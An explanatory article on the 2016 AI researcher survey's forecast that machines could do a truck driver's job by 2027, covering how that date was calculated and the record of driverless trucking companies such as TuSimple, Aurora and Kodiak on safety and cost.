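# The 2016 survey forecast that AI could replace truck drivers by 2027

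## The survey question and how the year 2027 was calculated

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI collected forecasts about artificial intelligence from researchers in machine learning, the branch of the field in which programs learn from data. The survey team asked when machines would be able to do certain jobs better and more cheaply than people, with truck driver first on the list. The team pooled the answers for truck driving into a single forecast, which gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do the job by 2027. The forecast covers only what machines could do, and does not estimate how many trucks will drive themselves or how many drivers will have lost their work by then.

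*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the survey, which Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans of Oxford and Yale universities. They contacted 1,634 researchers with papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main conferences in machine learning, and 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation offered a payment but did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views on the future of AI would have no special reason to take part. Those who did not reply had spent somewhat longer in the field (11.1 years on average, against 8.6) and had more citations, but neither seniority nor citations predicted respondents' views on the arrival of human-level AI.

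Eighty-two percent of the respondents worked in academia. The team chose them for their publications in machine learning and did not select for knowledge of freight costs or road safety, though answering the truck-driver question takes some of both.

### What the researchers had to forecast

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* reproduces the question's wording. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore any part of a job in which being human is an advantage in itself (the survey's example is sitting on a jury), and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The forecast would therefore come true if capable machines existed, even if no haulage company bought them.

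This test is demanding because machines must work unaided and beat human workers on both quality and price. They must do this for the whole occupation, which involves more than driving the truck.

The question does not specify a country, a kind of truck or how much better the machine has to be. It is also unclear whether the machines have to exist. For a separate set of narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, the team defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage the task in under a year if it chose to. It gave no such definition for the occupations, although a later question in the same block, about the automation of all labour, refers to machines that "could be built". A respondent could reasonably have pictured a working product on the road, or just the knowledge needed to make one. The team also told people to assume that science would continue without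 major disruption when they forecast human-level AI. It did not repeat that assumption for truck drivers, though this probably matters less for a ten-year forecast.

Only some of the 352 respondents saw the question, because each person received a random selection from the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 97 responses in 2016 to the question about all labour, before the data were cleaned. Truck driver came first in the same block, so the 2027 date is probably based on close to 97 people's answers as well.

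The team split these people between two versions of the question. The fixed-probabilities version asked in how many years the job would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being fully automatable. The fixed-years version asked for the chance that it would be so within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers, here with the other three occupations for comparison:

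| Occupation | Years until a 10%, 50%, 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5, 13.5, 20 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| AI researcher | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |

Across the survey, people who had to name a probability for a given year gave later forecasts than people who had to name a year for a given probability, though a perfectly consistent group would give the same forecast in either version. For surgeons, the forecast for a 50% chance was 30 years in one version and 50 in the other. The truck-driver answers are unusual because the two versions match exactly at ten years and differ only after that. At twenty years, one group gave a probability of 90% and the other 75%.

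That agreement at ten years is some reason to trust the middle of the forecast more than its tail. But "ten years" and "50%" are also among the roundest answers a person could give, and people may write 50% when they have no idea.

Wording had much larger effects elsewhere in the survey. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated within 122 years, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The truck-driver date comes from the block of questions that produced the 122-year figure. The 2016 respondents saw the truck-driver question only in that block, so there is no way to tell how much a different lead-in would have changed the answer.

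### From three points to a curve, and from many curves to a date

Grace and colleagues calculated the year 2027 by turning each person's answers into a full probability curve and then averaging the curves. They did not use the medians in the table.

Whichever version a respondent saw, the answers amount to three points on a graph, with years along the bottom and the chance that the job is automatable by then up the side. Through these points the team fitted a gamma curve, the cumulative form of a standard probability distribution for waiting times:

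$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}} \int_0^t x^{k-1} e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

Here $F(t)$ is the chance that the event has happened by year $t$. The curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. The shape $k$ determines how long the curve stays low before it rises, and the scale $\theta$ stretches it along the time axis. A computer fits the curve by least squares, which means finding the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the curve and the three points. Because only two numbers can be adjusted to fit three points, the curve will usually miss some of them slightly.

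With a curve for every respondent, the team took the plain average of their heights at each year:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

This average is the aggregate forecast, and the published date is the year in which $G(t)$ reaches 50%. Answers to both versions of the question go into it, because the team knew of no evidence that either version gives better forecasts. (Their paper describes the fixed-years points as 10, 25 and 50 years. The questionnaire and the results page both have 20, so the 25 looks like a slip.)

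An invented example shows what the averaging does. It is only an illustration, since the team fitted curves to individuals and never to the medians. Suppose one respondent gave exactly the median fixed-probabilities answers of 5, 10 and 20 years. A gamma curve with shape 3.5 and scale 3.15 years comes close to them, passing 10% at about 4.5 years, 50% at 10 and 90% at 19. Suppose another gave the median fixed-years answers. An exponential curve (a gamma curve with shape 1) that reaches 50% at ten years goes on to 75% at 20 and 97% at 50, which again is close. Their average runs as follows:

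| Years after the survey | Gamma curve | Exponential curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 29% | 21% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 92% | 75% | 84% |
| 30 | 99% | 88% | 93% |

Even odds by 2027 are compatible with a long wait. The averaged curve leaves about a one-in-six chance that machines will still be unable to do the job on the survey's terms after 20 years, in mid-2036.

In this example the average crosses 50% at ten years, which would be mid-2026, because both curves do. Real respondents disagree, which moves the crossing point. Suppose three people have exponential curves that reach 50% at 8, 10 and 25 years. The median of their answers is ten years. At ten years their curves stand at 58%, 50% and 24%, so the average is only 44%, because the lowest curve is 26 points below 50% and the highest is only 8 points above it. The average does not reach 50% until about year 12.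 Some spread of this kind among the 2016 respondents would be enough to move the date from mid-2026 into 2027.

Later work on the method suggests that how the curves are averaged matters more than which type of curve is used. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 edition of the survey. Replacing the gamma curve with more flexible ones hardly changed the aggregate forecast, but taking the median of people's curves instead of the mean changed it a great deal. He had very low confidence that using the median was an improvement. He looked at forecasts for the automation of all tasks or all occupations, on which opinions spread over a century or more. For truck drivers, the choice between mean and median can have done little harm, because the raw median and the aggregate differ by about a year at most.

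The regional results support this. Grace and colleagues computed aggregate forecasts by the region where respondents took their first degree. For truck drivers, the 50% point came 13.2 years after 2016 for Europe, 10.6 for North America and 10.2 for Asia. All three curves were at or below 50% at 10.2 years and at or above it at 13.2, so their average must reach 50% between those points, a range that includes 2027.

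The paper's first version printed these figures in the wrong row, the one for retail salespeople. The row for truck drivers held 46.4, 41.0 and 31.4 years, which would put the date between 2047 and 2062 and contradict the paper's abstract. Those numbers fit surgeons, for whom the published date is 2053. A later version corrected the table.

With the rows in order, the regional gap for truck drivers is slight. Respondents from Asia and North America differed by 44 years on human-level AI but by only about five months on truck drivers. Europeans' forecast for truck drivers was about three years later than either, which is not much of a difference between groups this small. If 97 people answered and they divided by region in the same proportions as the whole sample, each region's figure is based on fewer than 30 people.

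### The same question in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts has repeated the survey twice with nearly identical questions. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) kept the wording for truck drivers and drew 738 responses from authors at the same two conferences between 12 June and 3 August. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), run that October, expanded to six publication venues and drew 2,778 responses, of which 774 covered the question on all labour.

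Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that the 50% date for truck drivers was later in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in the 2016 survey. Their chart places both newer dates among the milestones expected between about 2025 and 2035, so the forecast slipped by years rather than decades.

Researchers' answers about truck driving barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 repeats of the survey. The aggregate forecast was earlier in 2023, but a significance test in the 2024 preprint found a difference of 0.14 years in the answers, with a confidence interval of roughly two and a half years on either side (p = 0.908). Over the same period, the forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years closer. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but it seems not to have changed researchers' expectations about trucks, whatever its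 effect on their expectations of AI in general.

A more precise figure for 2022 comes second-hand from HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated...* (2023), a chart drawn from the survey. It shows a 90% probability that the whole occupation of truck driver becomes automatable within 50 years. The corresponding median in 2016 was 95%. HolonIQ's notes describe the 2022 figure as "90% automation", which mistakes the probability for a share of jobs.

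The later dates are mild evidence against 2027. People who answered in 2022 had seen six more years of work on self-driving vehicles and were less optimistic about the date. But they were largely different people from the 2016 respondents, and the shift wasn't specific to truck driving. Of the 18 tasks that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later forecast dates.

A further round of the survey took place in 2024. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). The AI Impacts blog had listed no results by the end of October 2025.

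### What a 50% forecast commits its makers to

The Brier score is a common way to grade a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A forecast of 50% scores $(0.5-1)^2 = 0.25$ if the event occurs and $(0.5-0)^2 = 0.25$ if it does not, so the headline forecast will get the same score whether or not AI can replace truck drivers by 2027.

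The outcome affects a forecaster's score more when the forecast is further from 50%. Someone who gave 90% for the same date would score 0.01 if AI could replace truck drivers by then and 0.81 if it could not. Someone who gave 10% would get the reverse. The outcome in 2027 can show which of these two forecasts was better, but it cannot show whether the researchers who said 50% were right or wrong.

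The rest of the curve can be tested because it gives a probability for every date. The averaged curve from the invented example, used here in place of the real one, gave machines a 21% chance of passing the survey's test by mid-2021, 50% by mid-2026 and 84% by mid-2036. If machines first pass in 2030, the three forecasts score 0.04, 0.25 and 0.03. The average is about 0.11, which is better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. If machines still fail the test in mid-2036, the last score becomes 0.70 and the average rises to 0.33, which is worse than 0.25. Most of the evidence about the forecast's accuracy will come in the decade after 2027.

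Even so, one occupation graded at three dates is still one event, and a sensible forecast can fail through bad luck. Many separate events would be a better guide to the forecasters' skill. In 2017, Grace and colleagues pointed to the survey's 32 narrow tasks as a future check of this kind, since the aggregate forecast gave 20 of them at least even odds of becoming feasible within ten years. Truck driving is not among the 32. Those tasks also use the easier definition of feasibility, based on what a well-resourced laboratory could do within a year. Most of them don't require comparing costs, so a forecaster could do well on all 32 and still misjudge when a machine will haul freight for less money than a person does.

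## Driving unaided: from TuSimple's test run to Aurora's Texas routes

The survey asked when "unaided machines" could do a truck driver's job, and left respondents to decide what kinds of aid that ruled out. Self-driving trucks have had very different amounts of human help, so whether they count as unaided depends on which kinds of help are ruled out.

### What "unaided" could mean

Most self-driving trucks on public roads have carried a safety driver, a licensed trucker who sits at the wheel and takes over if the software makes a mistake. These trucks do not meet the survey's test, even if the driver rarely steps in, because a person still has to catch the machine's errors.

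"Observer" is a looser term for a person who rides in the cab and may have no duty to take over. If the observer does nothing, the machine is driving unaided. The survey asked about feasibility, so the observer's presence alone shouldn't count against the machine. But unless the company publishes every intervention, outsiders cannot tell whether an observer prevented a crash or was never needed.

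Whether a truck that gets remote assistance is driving unaided is disputed. The cab is empty, but people elsewhere follow the trip and can send the truck guidance, for example by confirming that it may cross a solid line to get around a stalled car. They do not steer it. Human truckers also get help from dispatchers, who reroute them, and mechanics, who come out to them, and this isn't usually taken to mean that they can't do their job. But a trucker who met the stalled car would decide alone what to do, and such decisions are part of driving.

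How often the truck needs advice and what happens if nobody answers both matter a lot, but truck companies have published little about either. A truck that can eventually find its own way round depends on people much less than one that stays on the shoulder until someone replies. A fair reading of the survey would probably allow occasional but not constant advice, though the questionnaire is unclear on this.

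A truck that drove with nobody in the cab and no remote assistance would meet the survey's wording however it is interpreted. No company is known to haul freight on public roads that way.

### How a self-driving truck works

The truck's software repeats a cycle many times a second. It first senses the truck's surroundings. Cameras detect signs, lights and lane markings, while radar measures distance and speed and works well in rain and fog. Lidar uses laser light to measure distance and build a three-dimensional picture. The software combines these readings, usually with a detailed stored map, to work out where the truck is and what is around it.

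The software then predicts where each nearby vehicle could be over the next several seconds. It often considers several possibilities, such as a car on a slip road merging ahead of the truck or behind it. Planning software then compares paths the truck could take, rejects those that come too close to anything, and sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

A truck with no one aboard must also handle its own faults. It needs backup steering, braking, power and computing so that it can still stop safely after any single failure. Software from Pittsburgh-based Aurora Innovation can pull a faulty truck over somewhere safe and resume the trip when able, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). Many of the parts involved are built into the truck, so its manufacturer has a say in whether it can run with no one in the cab.

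A loaded tractor-trailer is harder to automate than a car partly because of its weight, up to 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes) on most US highways. Once the brakes are on, the distance a vehicle needs to stop is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed and $a$ its rate of deceleration. At 65 miles per hour (29 metres per second), a loaded truck braking hard at 4 metres per second squared needs about 105 metres. A car that can brake twice as hard needs half that. If a wet road halves the truck's deceleration, its stopping distance doubles to 210 metres. Slowing gently, at 1 metre per second squared, takes about 420 metres, and gentle braking is what a truck should do whenever it can, to keep the load in place and avoid surprising the traffic behind.

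These distances explain why truck developers want sensors with a much longer range than a city robotaxi needs. On a July 2026 call with investors, Aurora (2026) said its newest lidar has a range of one kilometre, which it equated to more than 34 seconds of reaction time at highway speed. That is how long the truck would take to reach a stationary object one kilometre away. To brake gently to a stop, it must start 420 metres from the object, which still leaves a generous margin of about 20 seconds to identify the object and choose what to do.

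The trailer adds a second difficulty, because it pivots behind the tractor and its wheels cut inside the tractor's path on a turn. If the hitch follows a circle of radius $R$ and the trailer's wheels are a distance $L$ behind it, the wheels settle on a circle of radius $\sqrt{R^2-L^2}$. With a 20-metre turning radius and wheels 12 metres back, the wheels follow a 16-metre circle, four metres inside the hitch's path. On a short street corner, the turn ends before the gap gets that wide. On a slippery road, hard braking can make the tractor and trailer fold together. The trailer also blocks the view directly behind, and haulers often swap trailers, so the weight and handling change from one trip to the next.

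Highways make up for some of this because they have few pedestrians, no oncoming traffic on the same carriageway and long stretches where little happens. Developers therefore start with a narrow operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which the system is designed to work. A claim that a truck is driverless means little unless it specifies that domain.

### Otto and Starsky

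Otto, a San Francisco start-up that Uber had just bought, made the first famous delivery by a self-driving truck in October 2016, four months after the survey closed. The truck carried beer about 120 miles down Interstate 25 in Colorado, from Fort Collins to Colorado Springs, accompanied by police cars. A professional driver took it onto the highway and then moved to the sleeper berth, a few steps from the wheel, while the software handled the highway driving in good conditions. Uber closed its truck programme in 2018.

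In June 2019, a Starsky Robotics truck drove a little over nine miles of public highway in Florida with nobody inside. In Starsky's design, software drove on the highway, and a person in an office steered the truck over a video link where the driving was more complicated. This is remote driving, which goes well beyond remote assistance, so the design still needed a human truck driver.

Starsky ran out of money and closed in early 2020. Its co-founder Stefan Seltz-Axmacher blamed investors who cared more about new features than about safety. He also blamed the technology, arguing that machine learning was improving more and more slowly at handling the rare situations that matter most on the road.

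### TuSimple

TuSimple, a San Diego company founded in 2015, came closer to the survey's test than either. On the night of 22 December 2021, it ran a tractor-trailer from a rail yard in Tucson, Arizona, to a distribution centre in the Phoenix area. The truck covered a little over 80 miles in about an hour and twenty minutes, driving on highway and city streets in ordinary traffic. Nobody was in the cab, and TuSimple said nobody controlled the truck remotely.

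A survey vehicle drove about five miles ahead of the truck to look for obstacles and roadworks, and unmarked police vehicles followed about half a mile behind. A scout that finds trouble in advance removes some of the rare events that make driverless trucking difficult. TuSimple repeated the run several times in the following weeks but never turned it into a regular service. The runs are good evidence that software could drive a truck from one depot to another on a chosen night, but much weaker evidence that it could do so every night without a scout.

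On 6 April 2022, another TuSimple truck, this time with a safety driver at the wheel, suddenly swung left on Interstate 10 near Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt. According to an internal company document reported by The Wall Street Journal that August, someone in the cab had tried to engage the self-driving system before it was ready, and the software carried out a left-turn command stored two and a half minutes earlier. At 65 miles per hour, a truck covers about 2.7 miles in that time.

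TuSimple blamed the crash on human error, said that it had grounded its fleet, and added an automatic check to prevent a repeat. Engineering researchers who spoke to the newspaper thought the blame was misplaced, because the software should have discarded such an old command and refused to engage. Their argument is stronger, at least by the survey's test, because a machine that works unaided must be able to detect when it is unfit to drive. Federal truck-safety regulators opened an investigation.

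TuSimple's decline had more to do with its ownership. In October 2022 the board dismissed the chief executive and co-founder, Xiaodi Hou, after an internal inquiry into the company's dealings with Hydron, a hydrogen-truck start-up run by TuSimple's other co-founder, Mo Chen. The board said TuSimple had shared confidential information with Hydron. US agencies were reportedly looking into whether the company had improperly passed technology to a Chinese-backed business. Hou denied any wrongdoing. Within two weeks he and Chen had used their voting power to remove most of the board.

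Navistar, which was to build TuSimple's trucks, ended their partnership that December, and TuSimple cut about a quarter of its staff. A year later TuSimple announced it was winding down in the United States, and in 2024 it left the Nasdaq stock exchange and turned to animation and video games. Embark, a rival, had closed in 2023. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, calls the industry of the early 2020s "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects". The closures suggest that the work took longer than investors were willing to fund, though TuSimple's boardroom dispute makes it hard to draw any lesson about the technology from its case. Hou later founded another driverless-truck company, Bot Auto.

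### Aurora's service in Texas

Aurora supplies a self-driving system for trucks that other companies build. At the end of April 2025 it began hauling customers' freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. It limited these runs to daytime and clear weather, according to Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025).

The driver's seat stayed empty for only a couple of weeks before Paccar, which had built the trucks, asked Aurora to put an observer in it. Trucking Dive attributes the request to Paccar's concern about prototype parts. According to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025), Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, maintained that the truck did not need an observer but said Aurora would respect its partner's wishes. Aurora then bought trucks from a different manufacturer, International, to run without observers,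 which fits this account.

Aurora went on counting its miles as "driverless" after the observer came back, and widened the operating domain in the meantime:

| Date | Miles Aurora counted as driverless | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | More than 20,000 | Dallas–Houston by day, in clear weather |
| October 2025 | More than 100,000 | Also at night (from July), and 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso |
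| January–February 2026 | More than 250,000 | Also in rain, fog and heavy wind |
| End of June 2026 | Nearly 440,000 | Ten routes, some of them as far as Phoenix and Laredo |

The October total and the El Paso route come from Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), and the January total from its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Urmson announced the extension to bad weather in the *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call* in February 2026. The ten routes link five pairs of cities, with each direction counted separately. According to Transport Topics, the pairs are Dallas–Houston, Dallas–Laredo, Fort Worth–El Paso, Fort Worth–Phoenix and El Paso–Phoenix.

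Driving in rain and at night is the larger advance. A service that stops for bad weather needs human drivers in reserve, and a truck that can drive itself only by day is idle much of the time.

Aurora's 440,000 miles run from the launch to the end of June 2026, and for nearly all of that time an observer sat in the driver's seat. In May 2026, Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) still listed running without a "partner-requested observer" as a future step. Before then, the driver's seat had been empty only during the first couple of weeks of service, and some of those early trips had a person in the back of the cab. Aurora had covered just over 20,000 miles by the end of its first two months, so no more than about 5% of the 440,000 miles can have been driven with nobody at the wheel, unless the new trucks ran without observers for some time before their official launch.

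The other 95% of the miles still have some value as evidence. If the observers never took over, the software did all the driving on those miles, though with an observer aboard. Aurora's use of "driverless" amounts to a claim that this is what happened, but the evidence for it comes from Aurora. The total is also not large. Long-haul truckers commonly drive around 100,000 miles a year, so four or five of them would cover 440,000 miles in that time.

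On 22 July 2026, Aurora launched its second-generation trucks, which run without an observer, starting on the Dallas–Houston route (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). Aurora also uses trucks with nobody at the wheel to carry sand for the oil industry along Interstate 20, between a mine in Monahans, Texas, and a customer's site in Midland. These trips start and finish at customers' sites, while most earlier trips ran between Aurora's own terminals.

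An Aurora spokeswoman told Transport Topics that a roadside-assistance specialist may sit in the back seat of the new trucks on longer routes, to help with practical problems and not to watch the driving. TribLive reports that Aurora also monitors the trips remotely, so it is disputed whether even a trip with nobody aboard counts as unaided.

Few trucks were running this way at first. On 29 July Urmson put the fleet at 25 trucks, of which only "a handful" were the new Internationals, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The day before, Paccar's chief executive had emphasized that his company did not yet plan to remove people from its own self-driving trucks. Volvo, whose trucks also carry freight with Aurora's system, plans to start running them driverless in early 2027.

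Urmson expected 20 to 25 of the Internationals by the end of September and a fleet of about 200 trucks by the end of the year. Roush, the engineering firm that converts them, was due to reach about 20 a week. At that rate the last 175 would take nearly nine weeks, so the target left little room for delay in the autumn. Aurora was still aiming for 200 in October, according to *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026). By September, Aurora's trucks had passed half a million miles, a total that again includes trips both with and without an observer.

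### Kodiak, and driverless trucks outside the United States

Kodiak AI, based in California, has more experience than Aurora running trucks with nobody in the cab, but in a much easier setting. Since December 2024, its trucks have carried sand for Atlas Energy Solutions on private roads in the Permian Basin, the oil-producing region of west Texas and New Mexico. By the end of June 2026, Atlas owned 35 trucks with Kodiak's system, and they had logged more than 40,000 hours of paid driverless work, according to both Mogg and Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026).

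Aurora's 440,000 miles would take about 7,300 hours at 60 miles per hour. Kodiak's trucks drove more than five times as long, without observers. But an hour of slow driving on oilfield roads with little other traffic is weaker evidence that AI can do a truck driver's ordinary work than an hour on an interstate. The difficulties on oilfield roads are dust and rough ground, and a truck can usually stop if its software can't determine what to do.

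Kodiak is behind Aurora on the highway. It has hauled freight between Dallas and Houston with safety drivers since 2019, and says its trucks have driven more than 3.5 million miles on the route in self-driving mode. In August 2026 it began daily practice runs on the 219-mile route with the hardware and software it intends to use without a driver. In late September an observer was still in the cab, though Kodiak said its trucks were completing deliveries, including the streets at either end, without the observer taking control.

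Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of 2026. At the end of August it considered 93% of the work complete on its safety case, the argument and evidence a company uses to justify running without a person in the cab. Heavy Duty Trucking points out that the percentage is Kodiak's own measure, not an independent rating. It also gives little idea of the time remaining, because the last few items may be the hardest. Both companies are now looking beyond Texas and its neighbours. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that in August they received California's first test permits for such trucks.

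Outside the United States, driverless trucks have been used longest in mining. Rio Tinto began trials of driverless haul trucks at its iron-ore mines in Western Australia in 2008, and by early 2018 the trucks had moved a billion tonnes of material. Staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, supervise them. The Swedish company Einride began running a cabless electric truck on public roads in 2019, between a warehouse and a freight terminal in Jönköping. It covered a short stretch of industrial road at little more than walking pace, and a remote operator could take control.

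Rio Tinto's trucks have done far more driverless work than Aurora's. But Rio Tinto owns the roads, maps every route and controls the other vehicles on them, so its trucks rarely have to predict what a stranger will do.

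## Better and cheaper than a human driver: the evidence on safety and cost

To meet the 2016 survey's test, a self-driving truck must do the job better and more cheaply than a human driver. The survey did not define "better". A haulage company could compare crashes, punctuality, fuel use or daily running hours. Crashes should probably count most, since few people would accept more deaths in exchange for improvements in the other measures.

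### Hours, punctuality and Aurora's safety claims

The clearest advantage of driverless trucks is that they don't have to stop for rest. US law generally allows a trucker to drive for 11 hours before taking ten hours off. Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is more than 1,000 miles long, or about 17 hours at 60 miles per hour. With the required rest, a lone driver needs about 27 hours. Two drivers taking turns can match the driverless truck's time, but the company has to pay them both.

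Aurora also reports that its driverless trucks have delivered every load on time, but this is less impressive because Aurora chose when to run them. Aurora told shareholders that bad weather restricted its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. Human truckers work through most weather of that kind. Aurora has since relaxed those limits, but in July 2026 it still only planned to add driving in light snow.

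Aurora's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports no collisions "attributable" to its system in nearly 440,000 driverless miles. That count leaves out any crash that Aurora blames on someone else. Official crash rates for human truckers include every crash involving a truck, whoever caused it, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

On the same call, Urmson described a crash in Fort Worth earlier that month. An experienced driver was driving an Aurora truck with the self-driving system off when another vehicle ran a red light and hit it. Aurora's logs and a simulation indicated that the system had detected the other vehicle nearly six seconds before the collision and would have slowed down in time. That is plausible, but Aurora picked the crash and ran the simulation. Replaying human drivers' crashes also can't reveal crashes that only the software would have caused.

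Before launch, a company has no driverless crash record, so it relies on a safety case. This argument divides the claim that the truck is safe enough to run into narrower claims, such as that it drives well when everything works and stops safely when a part fails. Each claim needs evidence from road tests, track tests, simulations or engineering analysis. Aurora (2023) was still completing its safety case in November 2023, about a year and a half before its first driverless deliveries. Urmson said in 2026 that a third party had since validated it.

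A good safety case covers dangers that a short crash-free record would miss, such as a computer failing at highway speed. But "safe enough" is a lower standard than "better than human workers", and a safety case depends on how well the company has identified what could go wrong.

### How many miles would show that the trucks are safer

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is

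$$P(\text{no crashes}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

Setting this to 5% and solving for the rate gives

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true crash rate were higher than $3/n$ per mile, the chance of no crashes in $n$ miles would be less than 5%. Statisticians call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound and call this shortcut the rule of three.

Aurora's trucks had passed half a million driverless miles by September 2026, with no known fatal crash. That is too short a distance to provide much evidence of whether they are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Large trucks in the United States have about 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so ordinary truckers would have a better than 99% chance of covering the same distance without one. Aurora's record is compatible with a rate as high as 600 per 100 million miles, 400 times the human rate. Observers were also in the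 cab for most of those miles.

Driverless trucks would need to drive about 200 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they have fewer fatal crashes than human truckers. The trucks Aurora runs for the haulage company Werner each average more than 4,000 miles a week, or more than 225,000 miles a year, according to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). At that pace, 200 trucks would need about four and a half years.

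They would also need luck to drive 200 million miles without a fatal crash. Even a fleet twice as safe as human truckers would average 1.5 fatal crashes over that distance, with a 78% chance of at least one, since other drivers cause many of the fatal crashes that involve trucks. After one fatal crash, the fleet would need about 320 million miles in total to show that it was safer.

Crashes that injure someone are far more common, at very roughly 35 per 100 million truck miles, so they would show sooner whether driverless trucks are safer. Human truckers would have ten or eleven such crashes over 30 million miles. Four or fewer in a driverless fleet would show, at the same level of confidence, that it was safer. A fleet of 200 busy trucks could cover that distance in about eight months. The fairest comparison, though, is with human truckers on the same highways, and it would require more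 miles because interstates have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

Human drivers' safety record is also improving. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the US trucking industry's research body, examined federal crash data for its *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026). Between 2019 and 2024, the rate of fatal crashes involving heavy trucks fell by 13.9% and the rate of injury crashes by 15.3%.

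Driverless trucks have no record like that of Waymo's robotaxis, which had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. In Waymo's own analysis of those miles, which Fortune reported that November, the robotaxis were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Human drivers would have had many injury crashes over that distance, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

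Waymo's low crash rate is good evidence that software can drive more safely than people in a well-defined setting, but it does not transfer to trucks. Waymo's cars have driven mostly on city streets, where they meet pedestrians and junctions at moderate speeds. A truck's worst crashes happen at highway speed, when its long stopping distance and its trailer matter most. Aurora and Kodiak also use different software and sensors from Waymo's, so Waymo's crash rate is weak evidence about how safe their trucks are.

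### The cost of a driverless mile

Running a truck in the United States cost an average of $2.336 per mile in 2025, according to ATRI (2026). The driver accounts for 44% of that. Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026) gives ATRI's figures as 81.8 cents for wages and 21 cents for benefits, or $1.028 in total. A haulage company could save at most that much per mile by removing the driver, before any gains from running the truck for longer.

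Aurora plans to replace that cost with a fee from 2027, when it intends to start selling its system as "Driver as a Service". A haulage company would own the truck and pay Aurora for each mile the system drives. Aurora's finance chief, David Maday, said on the July call that the target price was at least 85 cents a mile. The fee seems to cover the sensors, computers and remote assistance, because Aurora counts all of these among its own costs.

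The table shows estimated savings for a customer on a short trip and a long one. The costs of the modified truck and terminal staff are guesses, included to show how much they could matter.

| Cents per mile | 200-mile trip | 1,000-mile trip | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay and benefits saved | +103 | +103 | ATRI's average for 2025 |
| Aurora's fee | −85 | −85 | Aurora's target |
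| Backup brakes, steering and power | −5 | −5 | Guess: $50,000 over a million miles |
| Staff who handle the truck at terminals | −25 | −5 | Guess: $50 per trip |
| **Saving from removing the driver** | **−12** | **+8** | |
| Truck's price spread over more miles | 0 to +17 | 0 to +17 | Calculated from ATRI's and Aurora's figures |
| **Total saving** | **−12 to +5** | **+8 to +25** | |

Long trips look better because the work at each end costs the same however far the truck goes. But the eight-cent saving on the long trip depends on the driver's wage. FreightWaves' *Trucking costs outpaced consumer inflation in ’25* reports average wages of only 72.5 cents a mile at truckload carriers with 101 to 250 trucks, and at that wage the saving becomes a small loss.

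The gain from longer hours could be larger than the saving on the driver. The average truck in ATRI's survey covered 85,991 miles in 2025 and cost 28 cents a mile to buy or lease. Spreading the same yearly payment over 225,000 miles would reduce that to 11 cents, which gives the 17-cent saving in the table. But a truck that runs two and a half times as far also wears out sooner, so the real saving is probably well below 17 cents. Owners also gain from hauling more freight with each truck, which a cost per mile doesn't include.

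Fuel and insurance offer smaller savings. Fuel cost the average truck about 48 cents a mile in 2025, so using 10% less would save about five cents a mile. Liability and cargo insurance cost 10.6 cents a mile. Maday said Aurora already gets good rates because of its safety record, but conceded that the record is still limited.

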